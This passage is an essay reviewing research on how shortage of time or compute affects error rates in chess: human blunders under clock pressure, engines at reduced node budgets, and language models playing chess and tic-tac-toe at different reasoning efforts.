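This is less of a contradiction than it seems. A rise in risk from 5% to 11% is large, but it still leaves eight or nine sound moves for every blunder, and on the flat part of the curve the time remaining is almost useless for predicting blunders. People are not especially good at predicting them either. Anderson and colleagues showed pairs of positions to 720 visitors from chess forums and asked them in which one the player had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the algorithm.

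*Otter* (2026) describes a program that takes the clock into account when predicting human moves but still predicts too few blunders. The program learns to pick the most likely move, and even a player in serious trouble is more likely to play a sensible move than any particular blunder. Dziwniel and Lu matched the overall blunder rate by sampling moves from the model's probabilities, but this method does not predict when people will blunder.

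The clock's value for predicting who will win falls in between. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) took one position from each of 4.8 million online blitz games and measured how often a forecast gave a better chance to a player who went on to win than to one who went on to lose. Random guessing would score 50%, while forecasts scored 55.5% using ratings alone and 61.9% using ratings and the clocks. The clock helps more here than with predicting single blunders, partly because a player can lose on time without making a bad move.

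Maia-3, a leading model of human play, predicted moves well when players had time to spare, but this did not carry over to play under time pressure, which its training data left out. It learned only from blitz games, and its developers dropped everything in a game after either player first fell below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu compared it with a larger version of their own model. On the kind of position Maia-3 had trained on, it predicted the human move only 0.4 percentage points less often than their model did. In the last 5% of the clock, the gap was 4.9 points. The two systems differ in other ways, but when Dziwniel and Lu gave their own model clock readings taken from other games, its lead shrank by 4.3 points, which suggests that most of the lead came from knowing the actual time left.

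## Whether lack of time causes the errors

In professional chess, the moves that players think about longest are on average the worst. This is the opposite of what one would expect if players blundered because they lacked time to think.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, studied more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 face-to-face games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and used the engine Stockfish to find the best move in every remaining position. They then estimated how a player's chance of choosing that move varied with the time spent on it and the time left on the clock. The estimates compare moves by the same player in the same game and adjust for the move number, who stood better, how much searching Stockfish needed, and how clearly the best move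 beat the second best.

| Change in the chance of playing the best move | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more minute spent on the move | −1.8 points | −10.8 points | −55 points |
| One more minute left on the clock | +0.08 points | +0.6 points | +2.2 points |

In classical games, an extra hour on the clock is associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points (60 minutes × 0.08) in the chance of finding the best move. Spending ten more minutes on a single move is associated with a fall of 18 points. The blitz figures look very large because a minute is a large part of a blitz game. Sunde and colleagues also sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups, from quickest to slowest. The chance of finding the best move fell steadily from group to group, by similar amounts in all three formats.

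Each estimate is the slope of a straight line, so the 5 points per hour can't show whether the last hour matters more than the first. The error curves from fast online games suggest that it does.

### Hard positions take longer

The most likely explanation is that players think longer about harder positions and still get more of them wrong. Slow moves could look worse on average even if extra thought improved every decision. Here is an invented example with 100 quick moves and 100 slow ones.

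| | Quick moves (1 minute) | Slow moves (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 90 moves, 70% correct | 10 moves, 74% correct |
| Hard positions | 10 moves, 30% correct | 90 moves, 40% correct |
| All positions | 66% correct | 43% correct |

Four more minutes of thought help in both easy and hard positions, but the slow moves do 23 points worse overall because nearly all of them are made in hard positions.

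Sunde and colleagues tried to account for difficulty by adjusting for complexity, the gap between the best two moves, and the time left. In classical games, this only reduced the fall associated with each extra minute from 2.3 points to 1.8. Because a position that is easy for an engine may be hard for a person, they also tried measures based on the human-play model Maia, but the result hardly changed. They conclude that the remaining association probably reflects how hard a position feels to the particular player, which no engine can measure.

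Players also decide when to stop thinking. Someone who sees a strong move plays it at once, while someone who can't choose between two moves keeps thinking and is more likely to be wrong whenever they stop. Sunde and colleagues relate this to a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, in which a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence about the options until more evidence is no longer worth the wait. A long wait therefore suggests that the evidence was weak, which can reduce accuracy by more than the extra evidence improves it.

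Thinking longer may also prevent worse mistakes. In the world championship games that Vidulich and Tsang studied, moves made in under a minute contained the fewest blunders, but those blunders tended to lose more than a pawn. As the players thought longer, they erred more often, but their errors were smaller. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra time may have kept the errors small. Sunde and colleagues did not find this trade-off in their data, where slower moves were also worse when measured by pawns lost.

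The 5 points per hour is not a causal effect either. As in the online games, a low clock may only be a sign that the player has been confused for some time. The estimate also compares moves on which the player thought equally long, so it leaves out the most obvious way a low clock could harm play, which is by making the player think less. Sunde and colleagues found that more time on the clock went with better moves only when they held thinking time fixed. They suggest that having more time left may help by reducing stress or mental load.

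One way to control for difficulty is to give the same positions to an engine of about the same strength as the players. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) did this for more than 100,000 moves by professionals in an earlier working paper, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*. They limited an engine until it played about as well as the humans, then used a much stronger engine to grade both. The humans did worse relative to the limited engine when they had less time left. If they had made more errors only because those positions were harder for everyone, the limited engine should have done worse in them too. This rules out some explanations based on difficulty, but the players could still have been short of time in positions that are hard for people and easy for an engine.

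### Changing the time allowed

Comparing games played under different time limits gives better evidence. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands added a blitz event to its usual slow one. Twenty grandmasters, including Kasparov, played in both, and their average rating was 2671. In their Study 1, Vidulich and Tsang matched each slow game with the blitz game between the same two players, which gave 104 pairs. Players had an average of three minutes a move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games, a 24-fold reduction.

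The average loss per move, counting every error the engine found, rose from 0.20 pawns in slow games to 0.38 in blitz. Errors became more common, on 27% of moves instead of 20%, and larger, at 1.45 pawns each instead of 0.98. Eighteen of the 20 players played worse at blitz. The average grandmaster at blitz played about as badly as grandmasters did in the slow games they lost, where they gave away 0.39 pawns per move.

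A 24-fold cut is about 4.6 halvings. If each halving increased the loss by the same percentage, that percentage would be about 15%, close to the roughly 13% implied by Chabris and Hearst's figures. The two studies use different measures, and neither has enough data points to show that the percentage is constant, but both suggest that strong players play modestly worse with each halving and that the effect accumulates.

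The organizers set the time control at Wijk aan Zee, so nobody was short of time merely because their game had been difficult. But the comparison between the two events wasn't a controlled experiment. The players faced different positions in each, and an opponent's blunders in blitz may lead to messier positions. The players may also have cared less about the blitz event.

Online games offer far more data, which the economist Greg Howard used in *A Check for Rational Inattention* (2023) to separate the effect of thinking time from the difficulty of the position. Within each time control, longer thinking again went with worse moves, by 0.04 pawns per extra second in three-minute games and 0.02 pawns in five-minute games. Howard then compared the two kinds of game, using the time control as an instrumental variable so that only the difference in thinking time it caused would count. In this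 comparison, each extra second improved the move by about 0.03 pawns. Players spent 1.7 seconds longer per move in the five-minute games, so they gained about 0.05 pawns a move, or two pawns over 40 moves.

This method works only if the time control affects moves solely through thinking time. That is doubtful, since people choose which games to play and may pick five-minute games when they feel more serious. Howard compared each player with themselves at the same turn of the game, which removes differences between players but not changes in a player's mood.

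Howard also estimated how much an extra second was worth at different speeds, this time matching moves by player, turn and the engine's evaluation of the position. The estimates below include only the improvement in the position and don't account for having one second less for later moves.

| Time controls compared | Gain in winning chances per extra second on a move |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds and 15 seconds | 2.8 points |
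| 1 minute and 30 seconds | 1.1 points |
| 3 minutes and 1 minute | 0.27 points |
| 5 minutes and 3 minutes | 0.06 points |
| 10 minutes and 5 minutes | 0.07 points |
| 15 minutes and 10 minutes | 0.07 points |

The value of a second falls about 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the average time per move rises about 16-fold between 30-second games and 15-minute games. If every doubling of thinking time were worth the same, the value of a second would also fall about 16-fold. So a doubling seems to be worth more when players have almost no time, which fits the steep end of the time-error curve. But the rows involve different groups of players, and the last three are too imprecise to rank.

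### The same position at different speeds

The surest way to hold difficulty constant is to find a single position that many people have reached at different speeds. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) picked two common positions on Lichess and collected more than 12,000 moves from each. They chose positions that differed in how much calculation could help. In one, Stockfish preferred the same move whether it searched one step ahead or fifteen. In the other, the deeper search found a different move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

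In the position where calculation didn't help, players did equally well at every time control. In the other position, they found better moves with more time, but beyond a certain point extra time made little difference. Weaker players gained the most, because stronger players already played quite good moves at the fastest time control. The results were much the same when Kuperwajs and colleagues sorted the moves by the time left on the clock.

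Two positions can't represent all of chess, and the people who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones. But the result suggests that the effect of hurrying on play varies so much between studies because it depends on how often the obvious move is wrong.

None of these studies assigned time limits at random. An experiment with a simpler game did, and it failed to find that more time helped. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), 30 people played four-in-a-row against a computer on a board of four rows and nine columns. They had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, chosen at random before each game.

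The researchers estimated how far ahead people planned by fitting a model to the players' moves. The model searches through possible continuations but sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board, such as three pieces in a row. By this measure, people planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

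The result is a useful warning that longer deliberation isn't always better, but it is weaker evidence against a time effect in chess. There were only thirty participants, and they had far less practice at four-in-a-row than tournament players have at chess. The estimates of planning and oversights also come from a fitted model, and another model might divide the same mistakes differently.

The chess studies suggest that lack of time does cause errors. Their results agree despite different weaknesses, neither of which easily explains both. Players at Wijk aan Zee faced different positions, though they couldn't choose the speed. Kuperwajs and colleagues could compare identical positions on Lichess, where players chose the speed.

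### Recognition or calculation

Lack of time could cause errors but have little effect on experts, and psychologists have argued about this possibility for decades. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that chess players build up a memory of "chunks". *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes these as groups of pieces that often occur together, stored along with typical moves and valuations. If expertise consists mainly of remembered chunks, time pressure should hurt novices much more than masters.

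An early test gave this only weak support. In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three masters with three class B (ordinary club) players in blitz games and in games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. A chess expert graded the moves by judgment. The club players' grades fell in blitz, while the masters' did not. But the grades did not separate the two groups even in the slow games, where the masters' ratings implied that they would win nearly every time. Grades that missed this difference would probably also miss a decline in the masters' play, and the study included only three masters.

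Kasparov's simultaneous games against grandmasters became the best-known evidence for recognition. Gobet and Simon called his drop in performance slight. According to Vidulich and Tsang's review, it fell from 2750 to 2646. By the Elo formula, Kasparov at full strength would expect to score about 65% against a player rated 2646. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubted that Kasparov would have called this drop slight. They reckoned it would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth at the time, and to about sixtieth by the time they wrote.

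Kasparov's 104-point drop is large among the few players who compete for a world title, but a rating of 2646 is still far higher than almost every other chess player's. He also had to switch between half a dozen games, so lack of time may not account for the whole drop.

Burns instead compared blitz results with ratings from slow games. Blitz leaves little time for search, so the two should correlate closely if fast processes explain most of the difference between players. The correlations were about 0.8 to 0.9 (the square roots of the 64% and 81% of variance explained). But they don't measure how much anyone's play declined. If every player's average error per move doubled in blitz, the rankings might not change. Blitz also isn't a pure test of recognition. Vidulich and Tsang cite work by Chang and Lane, who found that blitz players, especially strong ones, spent considerable time on selected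 moves.

Differences in skill predicted results less well at faster time controls, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches, in a study by Van Harreveld and colleagues. If strong players depended on recognition more than weak ones do, having less time to calculate should hurt them less, and their advantage should grow. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. The pattern could also arise because very fast games contain more accidents, such as slips of the hand, which would reduce the stronger player's advantage regardless of what strong players rely on.

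The most direct evidence on calculation comes from a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang also review. Players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud, so the researchers could compare the first move each player mentioned with the one the player finally chose. The final moves were better in both the stronger group, with an average rating of 2194, and the weaker group, with an average of 1836.

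| Players who ended up choosing the first move they mentioned | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker group | 50% | 25% |

Each player is compared with themselves in the same position, without time trouble, so neither differences in difficulty nor relief at having more time on the clock can explain the improvement. The improvement may overstate how much thinking helps, because the first move a player mentions isn't necessarily the one they would play if they had to move at once. Still, the stronger players abandoned their first idea in nearly four out of five difficult positions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts mostly play the first move that comes to mind.

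Some of the evidence for calculation comes from recognition theorists. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched faster and deeper and considered more moves. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. Gobet and Simon had already argued in *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998), a reply to the search theorist Dennis Holding, that recognition and calculation work together. A player who recognizes the three moves worth considering can calculate them far more deeply than one who has to consider thirty. On this account, a player who is short of time loses the calculation but still has a good shortlist of moves.

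That is consistent with how much skill players keep when they have little time. Howard notes that the lowest-rated fifth of players in 15-minute games made larger mistakes than the highest-rated fifth in 30-second games, so the difference in skill mattered more than a thirtyfold difference in time. Hurried experts therefore still play much better than unhurried novices, as the small-loss view holds. But if that view also means that experts barely decline, it is wrong, because grandmasters' losses per move nearly doubled at Wijk aan Zee.

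### Shortage and alarm

Running low on time gives chess players less time to calculate, but it can also startle them or make them hurry more than they need to. If a model has no information about its token cap, the cap can only limit how much it reasons, so the comparison with AI depends on which of these effects causes the players' errors.

On Lichess, a beep sounds and the clock turns red when a player's time runs low. *I analysed 68 million lichess games*, a forum post by an amateur analyst whom Howard cites as Antioch, plotted blunders against the time remaining and found a sudden jump at the moment of the alarm. The jump came with 20 seconds left in one time control, 40 in five-minute games, and 60 in ten-minute games. Ordinary time pressure would not obviously produce a jump at three such different points. Blunders then became less common for a while before rising again as the clock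 neared zero. Antioch's theory is that the sound shocks players into one bad move, after which they recover.

Other users objected that the alarm might only prompt players to speed up, and that nobody had compared games with the alarm on and off. Antioch agreed that the data proved nothing and apologized for the "clickbait" title, which had promised proof.

Howard found a similar jump in one-minute games, where the alarm sounds with ten seconds left. Mistakes were about 0.37 pawns larger just after the alarm, or 0.34 pawns larger when each player was compared only with themselves. But players also made unusually many moves just after the alarm, because those who had been thinking suddenly stopped and moved. Players still thinking when the alarm sounds are more likely to be in difficult positions, so some of the jump may come from the same bias that makes slow moves look bad. That bias could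 also explain why blunders decreased again a few seconds later, even if the alarm did not shock players into errors from which they then recovered.

Worse moves don't necessarily lead to worse results, either. Howard estimated that in one-minute games, an extra second of thought raised a player's chance of winning by at most 1.1 percentage points by improving the position, but lowered it by 1.7 points through lost time. Many players were thinking for too long, and an alarm that hurried them could have both raised their blunder rate and helped them win, though Howard allows that it might also have hurried them too much. Turning the alarm off for a random half of players, then comparing the two groups' blunders and results, would do much to settle the question.

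Outside chess, an experiment in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* separated the feeling of time pressure from a real shortage of time. Participants worked on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. One group had a 20-minute limit, which was long enough for almost everyone to finish without hurrying. They hurried anyway, and the average person used only half the time. They were less accurate than people who had no limit, and less likely to work out what the missing piece should look like before choosing.

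A time limit can therefore cause errors even when there is enough time. But the people with a limit in this experiment also thought for less time than those without one, so they may have made more mistakes because they chose to stop sooner, rather than because nerves made their thinking worse.

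## What happens when chess-playing machines get less time to think

Chess engines are the closest comparison with people who are short of time. They play the same game but don't get nervous, and a tester can cut their search budget by any amount. Two copies of one engine can play thousands of games in which only the amount of search differs, which is a cleaner experiment than anyone has managed with human players.

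### A move always in hand

A typical engine always has a move ready because it uses iterative deepening, which means it searches one step deeper at a time and can fall back on the last depth it finished. It first looks one ply (a single move by one player) ahead, scores the position after each of its legal moves, and keeps the move with the best score. Then it starts again and looks two plies ahead, scoring each move by the position after the opponent's best reply. At three plies it adds its own best answer to that reply, and so on.

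An engine that starts again at every depth still spends most of its time on the deepest search, because each extra ply multiplies the number of positions. If every depth takes three times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together take only about half as long as the last one (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2). The earlier searches also save time later, because the engine tries its previous best move first and can then skip many lines that are clearly worse.

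An engine that stops early misses a tactic just beyond the depth it reached. In an invented example, the engine's queen can take a knight defended by a rook, but that rook is also the only piece protecting the enemy king from checkmate. If the rook recaptures, it leaves the king unprotected and the engine can give checkmate. A search that ends at the recapture counts only the loss of a queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight, worth three, so the engine rejects the capture.

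| Depth of search | What the engine sees last | Score for taking the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | Its queen takes the knight | 3 pawns ahead |
| 2 plies | The rook takes its queen | 6 pawns behind |
| 3 plies | It can answer that capture with checkmate, so the rook has to leave the queen alone | 3 pawns ahead |

The engine takes the knight if it stops after one ply, but only because it hasn't looked at the reply. After two plies it sees the rook recapture and rejects the move. After three it sees that the recapture allows checkmate, so it can take the knight safely. In this position, then, searching two plies leads to a worse choice than searching one. Most engines reduce the problem with quiescence search, which follows every series of captures to its end before scoring a position. This would let the engine notice the rook's recapture after only one ply, but the engine would still miss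 the checkmate, because the mating move isn't a capture, and would therefore reject a good move.

A little search may sometimes also be worse than none on average. Alsakka (2026), in *EFFICIENT THINKING*, added search of different depths to a small neural network that could already choose good moves without searching. One ply of search lowered its rating by 34 points, while two plies raised it by 103 and six plies by 447. Alsakka explains the drop by saying that the program takes a piece when the one-ply search doesn't reach the recapture. The collapse view predicts this dip, but the evidence for the dip is thin. The ratings are uncertain by about 100 points, and the program used quiescence search, which should have prevented that mistake.

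### The cost of halving the search

Testers usually measure an engine's budget in nodes, the positions it visits while choosing a move, because the same number of seconds allows more search on a faster computer. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, pointed to a set of matches between copies of Stockfish in which one copy had twice as many nodes per move as the other.

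| Nodes per move | Wins for the larger budget | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 v. 100 | 4,237 | 441 | 3,322 | 40 |
| 6,250 v. 3,125 | 6,373 | 668 | 959 | 286 |
| 12,500 v. 6,250 | 3,098 | 514 | 388 | 286 |
| 102.4 million v. 51.2 million | 11 | 86 | 3 | 28 |

The last column comes from running the Elo formula backwards. In the second match, the copy with 6,250 nodes scored 6,373 + 668/2 = 6,707 points from 8,000 games, and its opponent scored the other 1,293. The rating difference is therefore

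D = 400 × log₁₀(6,707 / 1,293) = 400 × 0.715 = 286

Blass had thought each doubling was generally worth less than the one before. He was prepared for an exception at very small budgets, but not for the gain to rise as steeply as it did, from 40 to 286. A technical fault explains part of the rise. Kai Laskos, another forum member, pointed out in Blass's thread that Stockfish doesn't stop at exactly the number of nodes it is given. On Laskos's computer it could be off by about 1,000, so a match of "200 against 100" might have been closer to 1,200 against 1,100.

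Laskos therefore repeated the test with Critter 1.6, an engine that does stop exactly. Each row below comes from 4,000 games, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many games the side with the larger budget won for each one it lost.

| Nodes per move | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 v. 100 | 108 | 1.8% | 1.9 |
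| 400 v. 200 | 111 | 1.7% | 1.9 |
| 800 v. 400 | 188 | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 1,600 v. 800 | 404 | 3.0% | 12.1 |
| 3,200 v. 1,600 | 356 | 9.6% | 12.7 |
| 6,400 v. 3,200 | 302 | 17.0% | 11.9 |
| 12,800 v. 6,400 | 272 | 20.5% | 10.3 |
| 25,600 v. 12,800 | 231 | 23.6% | 7.4 |
| 51,200 v. 25,600 | 201 | 30.7% | 7.1 |

So the increase at the smallest budgets is real, though less extreme than Stockfish's faulty count made it look. One possible reason is that a few hundred nodes are too few to check each move against the replies. With about 30 legal moves on each side, there are about 900 move-and-reply pairs. Engines skip many of these, so the figure is only a rough guide, but doubling a very small budget may often just let the engine check more replies without finishing.

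Critter passes the test of direction at every step, since it never played better with fewer nodes, but it does much worse on the forecast test. Someone who had measured only the two smallest doublings would have predicted a gain of about 110 points for each later doubling, but the gain at 1,600 nodes was nearly four times that. Someone who had started from the large budgets would have seen the loss grow with each halving, and would not have expected it to shrink again below 800 nodes.

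### Draws, self-play and noise

The curve flattens at large budgets partly because of draws. Every draw pulls the score toward 50% and the rating difference toward zero. Between 1,600 and 6,400 nodes, Critter's gain per doubling fell from 404 points to 302. The copy with more nodes still won about 12 games for each one it lost, but more games were drawn. At still larger budgets the ratio of wins to losses also fell, so draws don't explain all of the diminishing returns.

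Most games between modern engines are draws. In one comparison in *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, copies of an earlier Stockfish drew 71% of nearly 26,000 games. According to the project's 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18, the new version gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, which corresponds to a score of only 57%. Yet in game pairs, where the engines play the same opening twice and swap colors, it won four times as many pairs as it lost. An engine can therefore become much better at finding moves while its rating barely changes.

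Blass (2026) wrote in the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 rating points but adds almost nothing for today's top engines. Blass gave no measurements. Another forum member objected that if doubling the time gains nothing, one should be able to halve it repeatedly without loss. The claim can therefore hold only over some range of budgets. Within that range, chess ratings are a poor measure of what an engine loses with less time. Blass suggested that similar games without draws might show larger gains from added speed.

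Self-play distorts the curve in the other direction. Two copies of an engine evaluate positions in the same way, so the one with more nodes searches most of the same lines as its opponent and then goes deeper. Chess programmers generally expect this to exaggerate the value of extra search. Against an opponent with different strengths and weaknesses, the extra depth would decide fewer games. Adding up Critter's gains between 100 and 51,200 nodes gives 2,173 points, which is therefore probably too high.

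Small samples can also hide a loss of strength from a smaller budget. Alsakka once seemed to have found a way to search 4.8 times faster without losing strength, but the ratings that suggested this had a margin of error of 89 points. When the fast and ordinary versions played thousands of games against each other, the fast version was about 200 points weaker for the same amount of search.

### More recent engines

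The blog post *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* gives a better idea of how engines on these budgets compare with human players. It tested Stockfish 13 (2021) in more than 110,000 games, with budgets from one node to 256 million nodes per move. The tester tied the ratings to Fruit, an older engine rated 2830 on a list calibrated with games against people.

Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes a move to beat Fruit, and fewer than 1,000 to beat a reasonably good club player. So a hundredfold cut was enough to drop it from the level of the world's best players to that of an amateur. At the highest budgets, it lost only about 100 points from a sixteenfold cut, or 25 for each halving. That is close to the 28 points in the 2018 match at 51.2 million nodes, even though Stockfish had since adopted a neural network for scoring positions.

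These results could support both the small-loss and gradual-loss views, because the effect of halving an engine's compute depends on how much it had to begin with. On the most powerful computers, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, so halving its time would probably make little difference to its rating. The 2018 version lost ten times as many rating points when cut from 6,250 nodes to 3,125 as it did when cut from 102.4 million to 51.2 million.

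Leela Chess Zero loses less strength at very low node counts because it relies more on its neural network and less on search. In the same blog test, it played at a rating above 2200 with a single node, which means it evaluated the position with no real search. With 100 nodes it reached about 3000, a higher rating than any human has achieved.

The most recent measurements here are from July 2026, when Alsakka tested a much smaller network with Monte Carlo tree search. This method runs repeated simulations. In each one, the program follows a promising line of moves, scores the position at its end, and uses the result to decide which line to follow next.

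| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2448 | |
| 800 | 2734 | |
| 1,600 | 2780 | 46 |
| 3,200 | 2839 | 59 |
| 6,400 | 2903 | 64 |
| 12,800 | 2967 | 64 |

This is the steadiest curve and shows no sign of levelling off. Each rating is uncertain by between 76 and 115 points, so no single step means much, but the total gain of 233 points is too large to be noise. If the line is as straight as it looks, someone could have forecast the rating at the last budget from the ratings at the first few. The same line would be no use for forecasting Stockfish or Critter, whose gains per doubling are different and change along the curve.

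### Failures on single positions

A rating is an average over thousands of positions, so it can fall smoothly while the engine fails abruptly on a few of them. In any one position, the engine may choose one move up to a certain search depth and then switch to another, as Stockfish did in one of the two Lichess positions that Kuperwajs and colleagues studied. A forum member in Blass's 2026 thread said that extra time brings diminishing returns because each new depth takes longer to search, which gives the engine fewer chances per minute to switch moves.

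Rare oversights can cause a large difference in rating. Suppose that with a smaller budget, an engine plays 98% of its moves as well as before but overlooks a tactic on the other 2%, and each oversight loses the game. In a game of 40 moves, its chance of avoiding an oversight is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If it scores half the points in games without an oversight and none in the rest, its total score is 22%, which corresponds to a loss of about 217 Elo points.

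Real engines may well behave like this. A commenter on the blog test of Stockfish 13 had watched Stockfish 15 play with its search limited to four plies. They estimated its strength at 1700 to 1900 and thought it played like an experienced person who sometimes missed a complicated tactic. This is only one person's impression, and the match results above don't show which positions the weaker copy got wrong. But the description also fits strong players in time trouble, most of whose moves are still sound.

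A tester can use a smooth curve to predict how many more games an engine will lose with half the nodes, but not the positions in which it will lose them.

### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models can also play chess, but they may write an illegal move, whereas an engine picks from a list of legal ones. Cutting a language model's reasoning can therefore lead to worse moves or no valid move at all.

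In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played full games, using tools to look at the board, list the legal moves and make a move. A model that repeatedly failed to give a valid command lost the game. Most models struggled even against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The strongest model rated against an engine, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached only 758 Elo.

The models played much better with more reasoning effort. In this study, a blunder is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini, also from 2025, blundered on 11.2% of moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort, while its share of best moves rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. If the errors are independent, it would play ten moves without a blunder about 30% of the time at low effort and 65% at medium. Against the random opponent, o3 won 90% of its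 games at low effort and drew the rest. At medium effort it won all 30 games and needed about a third fewer moves.

Some of the drop in performance at low effort had little to do with chess. Kolasani and colleagues also gave o4-mini the board and the legal moves directly, so it only had to choose a move. At low effort, its score against the random opponent rose from 73% to 97%. By comparison, raising the effort from low to high improved the scores of the models tested by at most 20 percentage points. These figures are rough, with 30 games per setting, but they suggest that an agent with little room to reason may fail at operating its tools before it fails at the task. OpenAI's models also timed out more often at higher effort.

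### The same positions with more and less reasoning

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, the same 1,500 positions at minimal and at moderate reasoning effort. A third were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in games between masters, a third came from playing 20 random plies from the start of the game, and a third had pieces scattered over the board. They capped the loss on any move at 1,000 centipawns and assigned that maximum to every illegal move.

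| Positions | Average loss, minimal effort | Average loss, moderate effort | Tokens per move, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar openings | 51 | 12 | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 |
| Scattered pieces | 846 | 299 | 16,953 |

(Some of the averages in the table follow from the percentage improvements and overall averages that Pleiss and colleagues report.)

Cutting GPT-5's reasoning effort multiplied its average loss by about four in familiar openings, seven after random moves and three with scattered pieces. In the human data, too, time pressure multiplied the risk by less in the most dangerous positions. But GPT-5's loss with scattered pieces was close to the cap at minimal effort and couldn't have grown much more, which may explain the resemblance.

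Illegal moves account for much of the measured loss. At minimal effort, GPT-5 made them in a third of all positions and in at least 70% of those with scattered pieces. Even in familiar openings, its average loss was 51 centipawns with illegal moves included and 26 without them. This implies that about one move in 40 was illegal and that these moves caused half the total loss. A worse average can therefore come from a few complete failures among otherwise decent moves, rather than from generally weaker play.

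Pleiss and colleagues later tested two newer models, but only at their lowest reasoning settings. In familiar openings, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, lost 14 centipawns a move, nearly as good as GPT-5 after more than 3,000 tokens. With scattered pieces, it lost 729 centipawns a move, much closer to GPT-5's result at minimal effort than at moderate effort. Gemini seems not to need reasoning in positions that are common in its training data, but still largely needs it in strange ones. A curve fitted to GPT-5's results would have predicted Gemini's badly in familiar openings and rather better with scattered pieces.

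Banning written reasoning can have a surprisingly small effect on single moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the same 1,000 positions with and without written reasoning. It calls the condition without reasoning "bullet", though there was no clock. The table below shows how often a move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's top three when the models were not given a list of legal moves.

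| Model | Top-three moves, reasoning allowed | Top-three moves, reasoning banned | Legal moves, reasoning allowed | Legal moves, reasoning banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.3% | 28.7% | 71.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2% | 17.9% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.0% | 15.9% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9% | 12.7% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

In single-move tests, three of the four models made more legal moves when they couldn't reason, and they chose moves almost as well. In complete games, however, Liu and colleagues found that banning reasoning lowered ratings by 103 to 171 points for the models they rated with and without it. They conclude that the ban severely impairs play. The single-move results don't support such a strong conclusion for every model, and each rating is uncertain by 100 points or more.

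These models also had no special training in long reasoning, so a smaller budget may have hurt their performance only a little. GPT-5, which has that training, performed much worse at low effort. Much of the disagreement over how much performance models lose may come from differences in how well they can use a larger budget.

Most chess results for models released in 2026 cover only one reasoning budget per model. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of one chess table in April, with a rating of 1869. In another test, *LLMs and path autonomy*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 played two games at high effort, with a limit of 128,000 tokens a move. Neither result shows how much worse these models would play with a smaller budget.

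### Tic-tac-toe and four-in-a-row

A computer can work out the best moves in every tic-tac-toe position, so errors can be measured exactly. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had two small versions of GPT-5 play at three levels of effort against a perfect opponent. They counted a move as an error if perfect play would never choose it, and left out positions where every move was equally good. This definition is close to the tablebase definition that Anderson and colleagues used for people.

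| Model and effort | Errors | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high | 7.8% | 1,899 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 11.3% | 763 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 24.2% | 351 |
| GPT-5 nano, high | 12.0% | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 15.7% | 3,527 |
| GPT-5 nano, low | 26.9% | 1,055 |

For GPT-5 mini, going from high effort to medium cut token use by 60% and raised the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. Going from medium to low cut token use by a further 54% and raised the error rate by 12.9 points. A proportionally similar cut therefore raised the error rate almost four times as much when the budget was already small. The human curve from three-minute chess has a similar shape, with little change at first and then a sharp rise. Three effort levels are too few to tell whether the rise is gradual or sudden, and the difference in error rate between high and medium effort is small enough to be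 due to chance.

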